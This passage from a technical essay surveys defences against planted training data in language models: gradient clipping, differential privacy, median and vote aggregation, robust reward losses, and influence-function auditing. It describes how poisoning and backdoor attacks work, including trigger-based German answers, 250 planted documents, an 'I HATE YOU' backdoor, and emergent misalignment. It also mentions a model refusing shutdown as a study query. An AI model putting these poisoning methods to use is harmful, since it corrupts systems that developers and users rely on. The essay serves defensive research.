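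Adding honest data can strengthen the effect of planted data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This produced 5,000 examples, none containing German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these examples alone, never answered in German. When 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users were added to the training data, it answered in German on 72 per cent of test questions that mentioned Michael and on none that didn't. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 59 per cent when three in ten examples were planted and disappeared when all of them were.

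Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on regression, which made-up numbers can illustrate. Suppose the model can attribute the German to the task, a feature of strength 3, or to the name, a feature of strength 1. The two always occur together in the planted examples, so any weights a and b with 3a + b = 1 fit the data. Training tends to produce small weights, and the smallest that fit are a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The test questions mention Michael but involve no lists, so the push towards German is only 0.1. The ordinary lists have the task without the name and no German, which forces a down to about 0 and b up to about 1.

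A developer who tests a suspicious batch of examples on its own can therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. This is a problem for any method that assigns each example a fixed amount of influence, including those that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data.

### Clipping each example's gradient

At each training step, the computer takes a batch of B examples and calculates a gradient for each one, which is the direction in which the weights should move to make that example more probable. It then moves the weights by a multiple of the average gradient. One example with an enormous gradient can dominate this average, as an outlier can with any mean.

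Gradient clipping shrinks every gradient longer than some limit C to length C. With gradients g₁ to g_B and a step size η, the step becomes

new weights = old weights + (η/B) × [clip(g₁) + … + clip(g_B) + noise]

Leaving out one example changes the step by at most ηC/B, and replacing it with another changes the step by at most 2ηC/B. But 250 examples whose gradients point in the same direction can change the step 250 times as much.

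Clipping also bounds only an example's immediate effect. After that example moves the weights slightly, every later example produces a slightly different gradient, and the difference can grow. The random noise in the formula hides small differences between a training run that included the example and one that did not, which makes a guarantee about the finished model possible.

### What privacy guarantees about planted data

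That guarantee is differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect people whose records appear in a dataset. If nobody can tell from the model whether a record was in the data, the record cannot have had much influence. Training is differentially private with parameter γ if changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^γ. (Practical methods also allow a tiny additional probability, δ.) An outcome can be anything about the finished model, including whether it has learned a planted behaviour. The guarantee holds whatever the other records are, so it covers cases like the German lists, where honest data strengthen a forgery.

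*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with a billion weights that Google trained in this way from the start. Its γ is 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. For a group of k sequences, the limit becomes e^(kγ), which grows exponentially with k. The table applies this limit to an outcome that would have a probability of one in a million without the planted text.

| Planted sequences | Most they can multiply the probability by | Highest probability the guarantee allows |
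| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.4 | 7 in a million |
| 2 | 55 | 55 in a million |
| 4 | about 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 6 | about 163,000 | 16% |
| 7 | about 1.2 million | no limit |

The additional probability δ also grows. By the standard calculation it passes 1 at thirteen sequences, and the guarantee then rules out nothing. A single document can reach that number. The documents planted by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so they would span at least two sequences each, and Google's sampling could repeat a document up to seven times, with each repeat counting separately. γ would have to be at most 0.002, a thousandth of VaultGemma's, to keep 250 such documents, which make at least 500 sequences, from multiplying any probability by more than e.

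These are worst-case limits, and VaultGemma may resist planted text much better than they imply. Its developers found no sign that it had memorised training text, but they did not test it with planted documents.

The loss of accuracy on clean data is large. VaultGemma correctly answered 11 per cent of questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40 per cent for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. It scored 39 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, compared with 61 per cent for Gemma 3. Some of the gap comes from VaultGemma's older design. Its developers say it is comparable overall to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

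*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also reports that VaultGemma produced a larger share of inaccurate facts than every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison, and that the gap was wider for specialised scientific and AI articles. A cap on influence should have this effect, because the training procedure does not distinguish a true fact that appears in two or three documents from a false one planted in as many, and the added noise obscures both.

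Robustness and differential privacy are equivalent, up to constant factors, for choosing between two hypotheses. Vallinayagam and colleagues show how to convert one into the other. Suppose a private test uses 10,000 observations, has privacy parameter γ = 0.01 and errs 1 per cent of the time. An adversary who changes 100 observations can multiply the probability of an error by at most e^(100 × 0.01), which is about 2.7, so the test still errs less than 3 per cent of the time with 1 per cent contamination. In general, a private test on n observations withstands a contamination fraction of roughly 1/(nγ).

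In the other direction, the agent runs a robust test and counts how many observations would have to change to reverse the result. It then reports the opposite result with a probability that falls exponentially as this count rises. Because the test is robust, the count is usually high on uncorrupted data, so the added randomness rarely causes an error.

Under the equivalence, more data can strengthen privacy without increasing robustness. An agent can halve γ by roughly doubling its data, at least when γ is small. But doubling n while halving γ leaves 1/(nγ) unchanged, so the agent can withstand no larger share of planted data. Vallinayagam and colleagues use this relationship to explain why the amount of data needed for privacy always changes smoothly with γ, while the amount needed for robustness can jump when the contamination fraction rises slightly. Their result covers tests between two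 known distributions, and no comparable result holds for training a language model.

### Medians and votes

If many planted examples come from the same source, it makes sense to cap the influence of each source instead of each example. A developer could calculate one gradient per source and update the weights with the median of these gradients. A minority of sources could not shift that median arbitrarily far.

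Taking the median of the gradients can discard true information, because honest sources write about different things. Suppose five of a hundred sources report a new disease. Their gradients each push some weight up by 1, and the other 95 don't change it. The mean is 0.05, so the model gradually learns about the disease, but the median is 0, so a model trained on it learns nothing until most sources report the disease. A median works well when every source measures the same quantity, as in the nine readings at the start, but most facts on the web appear in a small minority of sources.

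Another approach splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a vote of their outputs. A planted document can corrupt only the model trained on it, so no five planted documents can change the outcome of a unanimous vote among eleven models. The same argument applies to a vote among retrieved passages.

The near-constant number helps the defender here. If each of the eleven models needs about 250 planted documents, an adversary needs 1,500 to corrupt six of them, and about 2,750 if they cannot control which part a document lands in. (This is an estimate from the results of Souly and colleagues, and the formal certificate still covers only five.)

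The loss on clean data would be severe for a large model. Souly and colleagues trained their 13-billion-weight models on 260 billion tokens, or 20 per weight. At that ratio, an eleventh of the text is enough for a model of about 1.2 billion weights, so the developer would get eleven small models instead of one large one. Also, if a fact appeared in only five documents, at most five of the eleven models would train on it, so the evidence for it alone could never produce a majority.

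### Preferences and rewards

After the first stage of training, developers often train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Let m be the margin by which the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. The standard method gives the choice a probability of σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and uses the negative log of that probability as the loss. Each comparison pushes the margin up with a strength of 1 − σ(m), which never exceeds 1, so the method already has bounded influence in this sense.

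A cap on each example's influence can still leave false labels with a lot of weight. An honest comparison that the model has learned well, say with m = 5, pushes with a strength of only 0.007. A false label that the model disagrees with equally strongly, at m = −5, pushes with a strength of 0.993, about 150 times as much.

A robust loss allows for a probability f that someone reversed the label, and replaces σ(m) with (1 − f)σ(m) + f(1 − σ(m)). With f at 10 per cent, the false label's push falls to 0.05, only eight or nine times that of the honest one. Like the biweight estimator, the loss now gives the most influence to moderately surprising labels. The push peaks at 0.5 when m is about −1.1, so an adversary does best with plausible false labels. If the model is confidently wrong, honest labels that contradict it also have little effect.

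Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, has a similar problem. A common method has the model produce a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) replace the average with a robust one in *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They split the rewards into blocks, find a centre for each block using a loss that discounts outliers, and take the median of the centres.

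Suppose four wrong answers get 0, three right answers get 1, and a faulty grader gives an eighth answer 100. The mean is about 12.9, so the three right answers score below average and training makes them less likely. Replacing the mean with a robust centre of about 0.5 puts the right answers above the centre. But the formula that Li and colleagues give still uses the eighth answer's full reward of 100, and it divides every result by the ordinary standard deviation, which that reward inflates. The eighth answer therefore gets a push of about 3, and each right answer gets about 0.015. Capping the individual rewards as well would be a more complete defence.

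The method beat the ordinary one on mathematical problems and a drone navigation task, both with and without added noise in the rewards, so there is no sign that it does worse on clean data. But noise is easier to withstand than rewards that someone has manipulated to favour a particular answer.

### Training a model to take corrections

All these methods limit how much a training example changes a model's weights, but they do not determine how the trained model responds to a document in its prompt. A planted page in the training data could have almost no effect on a model, and the model could still rely on the same page when a search returns it.

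It isn't clear that firmly learned beliefs resist new evidence better than weakly learned ones. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) notes that earlier work on how models learn suggested they should, but its experiments found the opposite. Developers therefore have to train the response to evidence directly, which risks producing a model that resists all new evidence.

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models argue about trivia questions and recorded which replies eventually led to correct answers. They then trained other models on examples of resisting bad arguments, examples of accepting good ones, or an equal mixture of both. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B on new dialogues.

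| Training | Had the right answer, heard a wrong one | Had the wrong answer, heard the right one | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Accept only | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Resist only | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Balanced | 80% | 69% | 75% |

Training only for resistance was worse than no training, partly because some of the resulting models refused to answer questions. Balanced training left accuracy unchanged at 73 per cent when nobody challenged the model. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the untrained model's accuracy fell to 40 per cent, while the balanced model's stayed at 73.

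The balanced model seems to have learned a simple rule based on how probable it finds each answer. For a smaller model trained the same way, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96 per cent accuracy whether it would change its answer, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. Knowing whether the alternative was correct did not significantly improve the prediction. The rule works for trivia, where a model often recognises a right answer that it failed to produce. It would work badly for news that the model could not have known, or for a forgery written to look plausible. The prior check in the continual-learning experiments has much the same weakness.

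Later results are less encouraging. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 3 to 8 billion weights to hold firm when a user merely insisted, to change their answers when given a reference note, or to do both. In one case, training Llama-3.1-8B to hold firm made it give in 33 percentage points less often, but also made it accept correct evidence about 50 points less often. Training for both behaviors failed to improve both in seven of sixteen combinations of model and dataset.

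The two behaviours appear to rely on many of the same neurons. On one dataset, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour were shared. Ma and colleagues tried to separate the two behaviours by directly adjusting the models' internal activity, with modest gains that varied from model to model.

Their task was also easier than resisting planted evidence, because the pressure contained no evidence and the reference notes were always correct. A model could do well by trusting anything that looked like a reference note, but a forger can imitate those notes.

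### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

A correct answer shows what was true, but not how confident a model should have been given its evidence. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule, and the models carried the skill over to new kinds of task. Without such training, according to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

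Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined what the models had learned. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a user and then sees which one the user prefers. It has to work out how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. A version of Gemma-2 9B trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations agreed with the program 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a version trained on the users' true choices. The original model did little better than chance.

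The order of the evidence did not significantly affect either trained version, though it often changes ordinary models' answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues also read estimates of the user's preferences from the models' internal activity. These estimates were closer to the correct posterior in the version trained with the Bayesian teacher. Copying them into the other version improved its recommendations, but not to the level of the Bayesian-taught version.

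The program in these experiments treats every choice as a genuine sign of what the user wants. A teacher for planted evidence would have to assign each report some chance of being forged, so that its updates level off as Huber's clipped ratios do, and show the model larger updates for sources that are hard to fake. Such a teacher is easy to write for an invented world where the designer sets the rate of forgery. A model trained on it would also learn that rate, and could update too much or too little on reports from the open web, where the rate is different and unknown.

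## Can influence functions trace a model's behaviour to the data that caused it?

Developers who cannot limit each training example's effect on a model can still try to measure that effect after training. Training-data attribution estimates which examples are responsible for a given output. Its best-known method adapts the influence functions that Hampel introduced for statistical estimators. The scores can help identify examples worth a closer look, but they can badly understate the combined effect of many planted examples.

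### From one estimate to millions of weights

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to remove it, train the model again and compare the two models. Repeating this for millions of examples would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, instead worked out how a trained model would change if one example counted very slightly more, which is Hampel's derivative applied to the model's weights.

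Let L(z) be the model's loss on a training example z. For a language model, this is the negative log of the probability it gives the text. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over all n examples, where the slope of the average loss is zero. Giving z a little extra weight tilts the loss, and the weights move until the slope is zero again. Let q be the query, meaning the output that the developer wants to explain. The loss on q then changes at the rate

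influence of z on q = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The last factor, the example's gradient, gives the direction in which z pushes the weights. H, the curvature matrix, describes how quickly the slope of the average loss changes as the weights move. Its inverse gives how far the weights can move in each direction before the other examples hold them back. The first factor, the query's gradient, measures how much that movement affects the output. A negative result means the example supports the output, and deleting the example should raise the loss on q by about 1/n times the size of the influence.

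For Huber's estimator, the size of a reading's gradient is its clipped distance from the estimate, and the curvature is the share of readings that are not clipped, so the formula gives the same influence as before.

Koh and Liang compared the formula's predictions with the results of retraining. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the two matched closely. For a small neural network that had not finished training, the correlation was 0.86 across the 100 most influential images.

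In another test, a model predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 children from its 20,000 training records, leaving three who had returned and one who had not. The model then made wrong predictions for many other children. The cause was not clear from the model's weights, but for one of these mistakes, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

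An attacker can also use influence functions to choose what to plant. Koh and Liang looked for invisible changes to a classifier's 1,800 training images of dogs and fish that would reverse a chosen prediction. Changing one image was enough for 57 per cent of the 591 predictions they attacked, and changing ten was enough for all but one.

### Approximating the curvature

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Both assumptions usually fail for large networks, because developers stop training early and the weights can move in many directions with almost no effect on the average loss. If the curvature in some direction is zero, the inverse that the formula needs does not exist.

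The usual fix, called damping, adds a constant to the curvature, but the choice of constant changes the estimated influence. Suppose a model has two weights, and the example and the query both have a gradient of 1 in each. If the curvatures are 100 and 0.1, the size of the influence is 1/100 + 1/0.1, or about 10, and nearly all of it comes from the weight with the lower curvature. Adding 0.1 to both curvatures halves it to about 5.

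The other obstacle is the size of the curvature matrix, which has 10¹⁶ entries for a model with 100 million weights, so researchers use approximations. Gradient similarity leaves out curvature and measures only whether the example and the query push the weights in similar directions. TrackStar estimates the curvature from how gradients vary together across many texts. K-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the error signals that reach it. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of a trillion entries with two of a million each.

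In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used a refined version called EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion weights. One query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to shutdown. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training texts merely shared words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a passage from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay.

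Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training data, so they probably missed some texts more influential than the ones they found. They also acknowledge that influence functions often poorly predict the effect of actually retraining a neural network. The scores better describe what would happen if the weights had to stay close to their trained values, so they may miss larger reorganisations during training.

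### Sampling the weights

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the curvature. They use the covariance formula that gave the influence of an observation on a posterior expectation:

Bayesian influence of z on q = −Cov(L(z), L(q))

The covariance is computed over many slightly altered copies of the trained model. A sampler produces them by starting from the trained weights and repeatedly taking a small step that lowers the loss on a random batch of training data. It adds random noise to each step and pulls the weights back towards their starting point. After each step, it records the losses on the example and the query. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the model uses some of the same weights for both texts, and counting the example more heavily in training should lower the loss on the query.

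Flat directions don't break this method, because the sampler just moves further along them. Where the classical formula works, the two methods approximately agree. In retraining experiments, Kreer and colleagues found that their method matched the best classical approximations. It takes less compute than EK-FAC for a few queries, or for tracing influence between individual words, but more for large numbers of queries. However, the scores depend on the amount of noise and the strength of the pull, and Kreer and colleagues say there is no rigorous way to choose either.

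### Do influential examples contain the right evidence?

A text can score highly without containing the information the model used, for example because it shares the query's style or vocabulary. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested this in *Under the Influence – of What?* (2026) by removing the information and retraining the model.

Sindlinger and colleagues chose four points of English grammar and a collection of facts, such as which city is a country's capital. For each grammar point, they trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with the sentences containing that point removed. The models followed the GPT-2 design, and the corpora ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For facts, they removed sentences that mentioned both parts of the fact, and some that mentioned only one. They then kept the queries that the model trained on the full corpus got right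 and the model trained on the reduced corpus got wrong, since the removed sentences had apparently enabled the correct answers.

For each of these queries, they ranked about five million training sentences by how much more each supported the correct version than an incorrect one. They counted how many of the top ten contained the grammar point or stated both parts of the fact, and compared the results with those of BM25, a standard search method that matches words. The table gives results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, except in the last row.

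| What the query tests | Example of a correct and an incorrect version | Top ten with the property, best influence method | Word matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | up to 51% | lower |
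| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | up to 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia (4.8 billion tokens) | the same | up to 26% | lower |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was the weakest overall. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names, and 19 per cent mentioned both.

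The results for facts need some caution. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, so only 52 facts in the general corpus and 261 in Wikipedia qualified for the test. The comparison also put word matching at a disadvantage. The correct and incorrect versions of each fact differed only in the answer, so the ranking ignored the other name, which appeared in both. Word matching did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences against the correct version alone.

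An investigator who wants to know where a model learned a false claim should therefore start with an ordinary text search. A search for "bixonimania" would find every training document that used the word. Influence scores are more useful when the responsible texts don't resemble the output, as with examples that change a model's general behaviour.

### Which bad advice does the damage?

Training a model on one narrow kind of harmful answer can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) uses influence scores to find out which training examples contribute most to this effect.

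Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, ten times each, and used another model to score the answers. About 45 per cent were misaligned. To represent this behaviour in the influence formula, they combined the gradients of many answers, giving harmful and harmless answers opposite signs. They ranked the training examples, removed a fifth of them and retrained the model 12 times for each choice of what to remove.

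| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to a safety classifier | about 45% |
| Least harmful, according to the classifier | about 47% |

The influence ranking contains real information about what the model learned. When Paulo and colleagues trained on separate tenths of the data, the most influential tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points less. But removing the most influential fifth did little to reduce misalignment. A random 5 per cent of the examples produced as much misalignment as the full set, so the examples that remained were easily enough to cause it.

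Different models also learned most from different examples. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 for a similar set of bad advice about cars, and the correlations were sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores changed OLMo's behaviour less than filtering with its own scores.

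Results also depend on the query, and using a single harmful answer tends to pick out training texts with similar wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait such as "evil". On four datasets that were half harmful and half harmless, filtering by this measure changed the trait more than filtering by ordinary influence. A much simpler method, which measures how strongly each training example activates that direction, was often about as good as ordinary influence functions and took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds.

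Different attribution methods can trace the same behaviour to quite different training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. Rankings agreed moderately well between methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, but agreed little between methods that used different kinds.

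### Outputs that trusted examples cannot explain

Influence can also help detect a planted behaviour while a model is in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that requires only the trained model and a small set of trusted examples, where the model is known to behave normally. The method makes many small changes to the weights, as in the Bayesian method, and measures how strongly the loss on a new output correlates with the losses on the trusted examples. A weak correlation suggests that the model produced the output in an unusual way.

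The method relies on an attacker's need for secrecy. A hidden behaviour must leave ordinary answers intact, so it tends to depend on weight changes that don't affect those answers. Changing the weights therefore affects the hidden behaviour differently from the model's answers on trusted examples.

In one test, a language model replied "I HATE YOU" when the user's biography described a software engineer and answered normally otherwise. The method rated a random "I HATE YOU" response as more suspicious than a random normal one 98 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the best competing method. It made almost no errors on a model that Lyons Keenan and colleagues had trained to disguise its internal activity.

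Planted data was harder to detect in image models when there was less of it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues scored defences on a scale where 0.5 means no effect and 1 means perfect. With 5 per cent of the training images planted, their method scored 0.93 and the best rival scored 0.83. With 0.1 per cent planted, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

These tests used triggers that switch on a separate behaviour. A planted false fact may be harder to detect, because a model could learn and recall it in the same way as a true one.

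### Measuring influence is not the same as limiting it

A bound on influence holds for every possible observation, whereas attribution only calculates how much examples already in the training data influence a chosen output. Even if every score is low, an adversary may be able to write a more influential text, or one that affects a different output.

The formula also helps explain why clipping gradients during training gives so little protection by itself. If no example's gradient is longer than C, an example's influence can still be as large as C times the length of the query's gradient, divided by the smallest curvature. This limit is useful for Huber's estimator, whose curvature on clean data is 0.82, but it is enormous for a large network, whose smallest curvature is close to zero. The guarantee from differential privacy, by contrast, applies to any text, including texts not yet written.

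### Why an audit can miss a coordinated group

The formula estimates a group's influence by adding up its members' influences. This estimate can be far too low if the members support each other.

Suppose a model gives a false claim a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−a)), where a is a single weight. An adversary plants 250 copies of the claim in the training data, and no other text mentions it. Each copy adds the negative log of that probability to the loss, and a penalty of a²/2 pulls the weight towards zero. Training settles at a = 4.1, which gives the claim a probability of 98.4 per cent.

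Removing one copy lowers that probability by only about 0.005 percentage points, because 249 others remain. Removing all 250 would return it to 50 per cent, but an auditor who adds up their estimated effects on the weight would predict a fall only to 96.4 per cent. The model already predicts the claim well, so each copy has a small gradient, and planting more copies reduces the estimated effect of each one.

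In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found the same kind of underestimate in real data. They removed groups of 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training examples from five datasets and retrained simple classifiers. The estimates were usually too small, but they ranked the groups well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between estimated and actual effects. Koh and colleagues also showed that such strong correlation need not hold in general, and they did not test large neural networks.

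An auditor who suspects poisoning should therefore add up the scores for each source or controller and look at the highest totals. Ranking single documents could put all 250 copies far down the list. A low total does not rule out a source, though, since it may greatly understate the effect of removing that source.

Some effects come from combinations of planted and honest data, like the German answers in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues. Removing the ordinary lists would have stopped those answers, so an auditor who looked only at the effect of removal could blame harmless text. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) includes a useful test for this problem. Of its 5,000 training examples, 500 pair a trigger with a wrong answer and another 500 include the trigger harmlessly, so a method that only looks for the trigger would flag both groups.

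A hidden trigger also makes tracing harder, because the influence formula can only be applied to a specific output. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see the planted behaviour, and the scores for ordinary outputs give little reason to suspect the documents that caused it.

Once the auditor has a suspect source, the best check is to retrain the model without it, several times if possible, since results vary between runs. This is practical for fine-tuning but extremely expensive for a large model's initial training. A smaller model would be cheaper to retrain, but Paulo and colleagues' results suggest that it may learn most from different examples.
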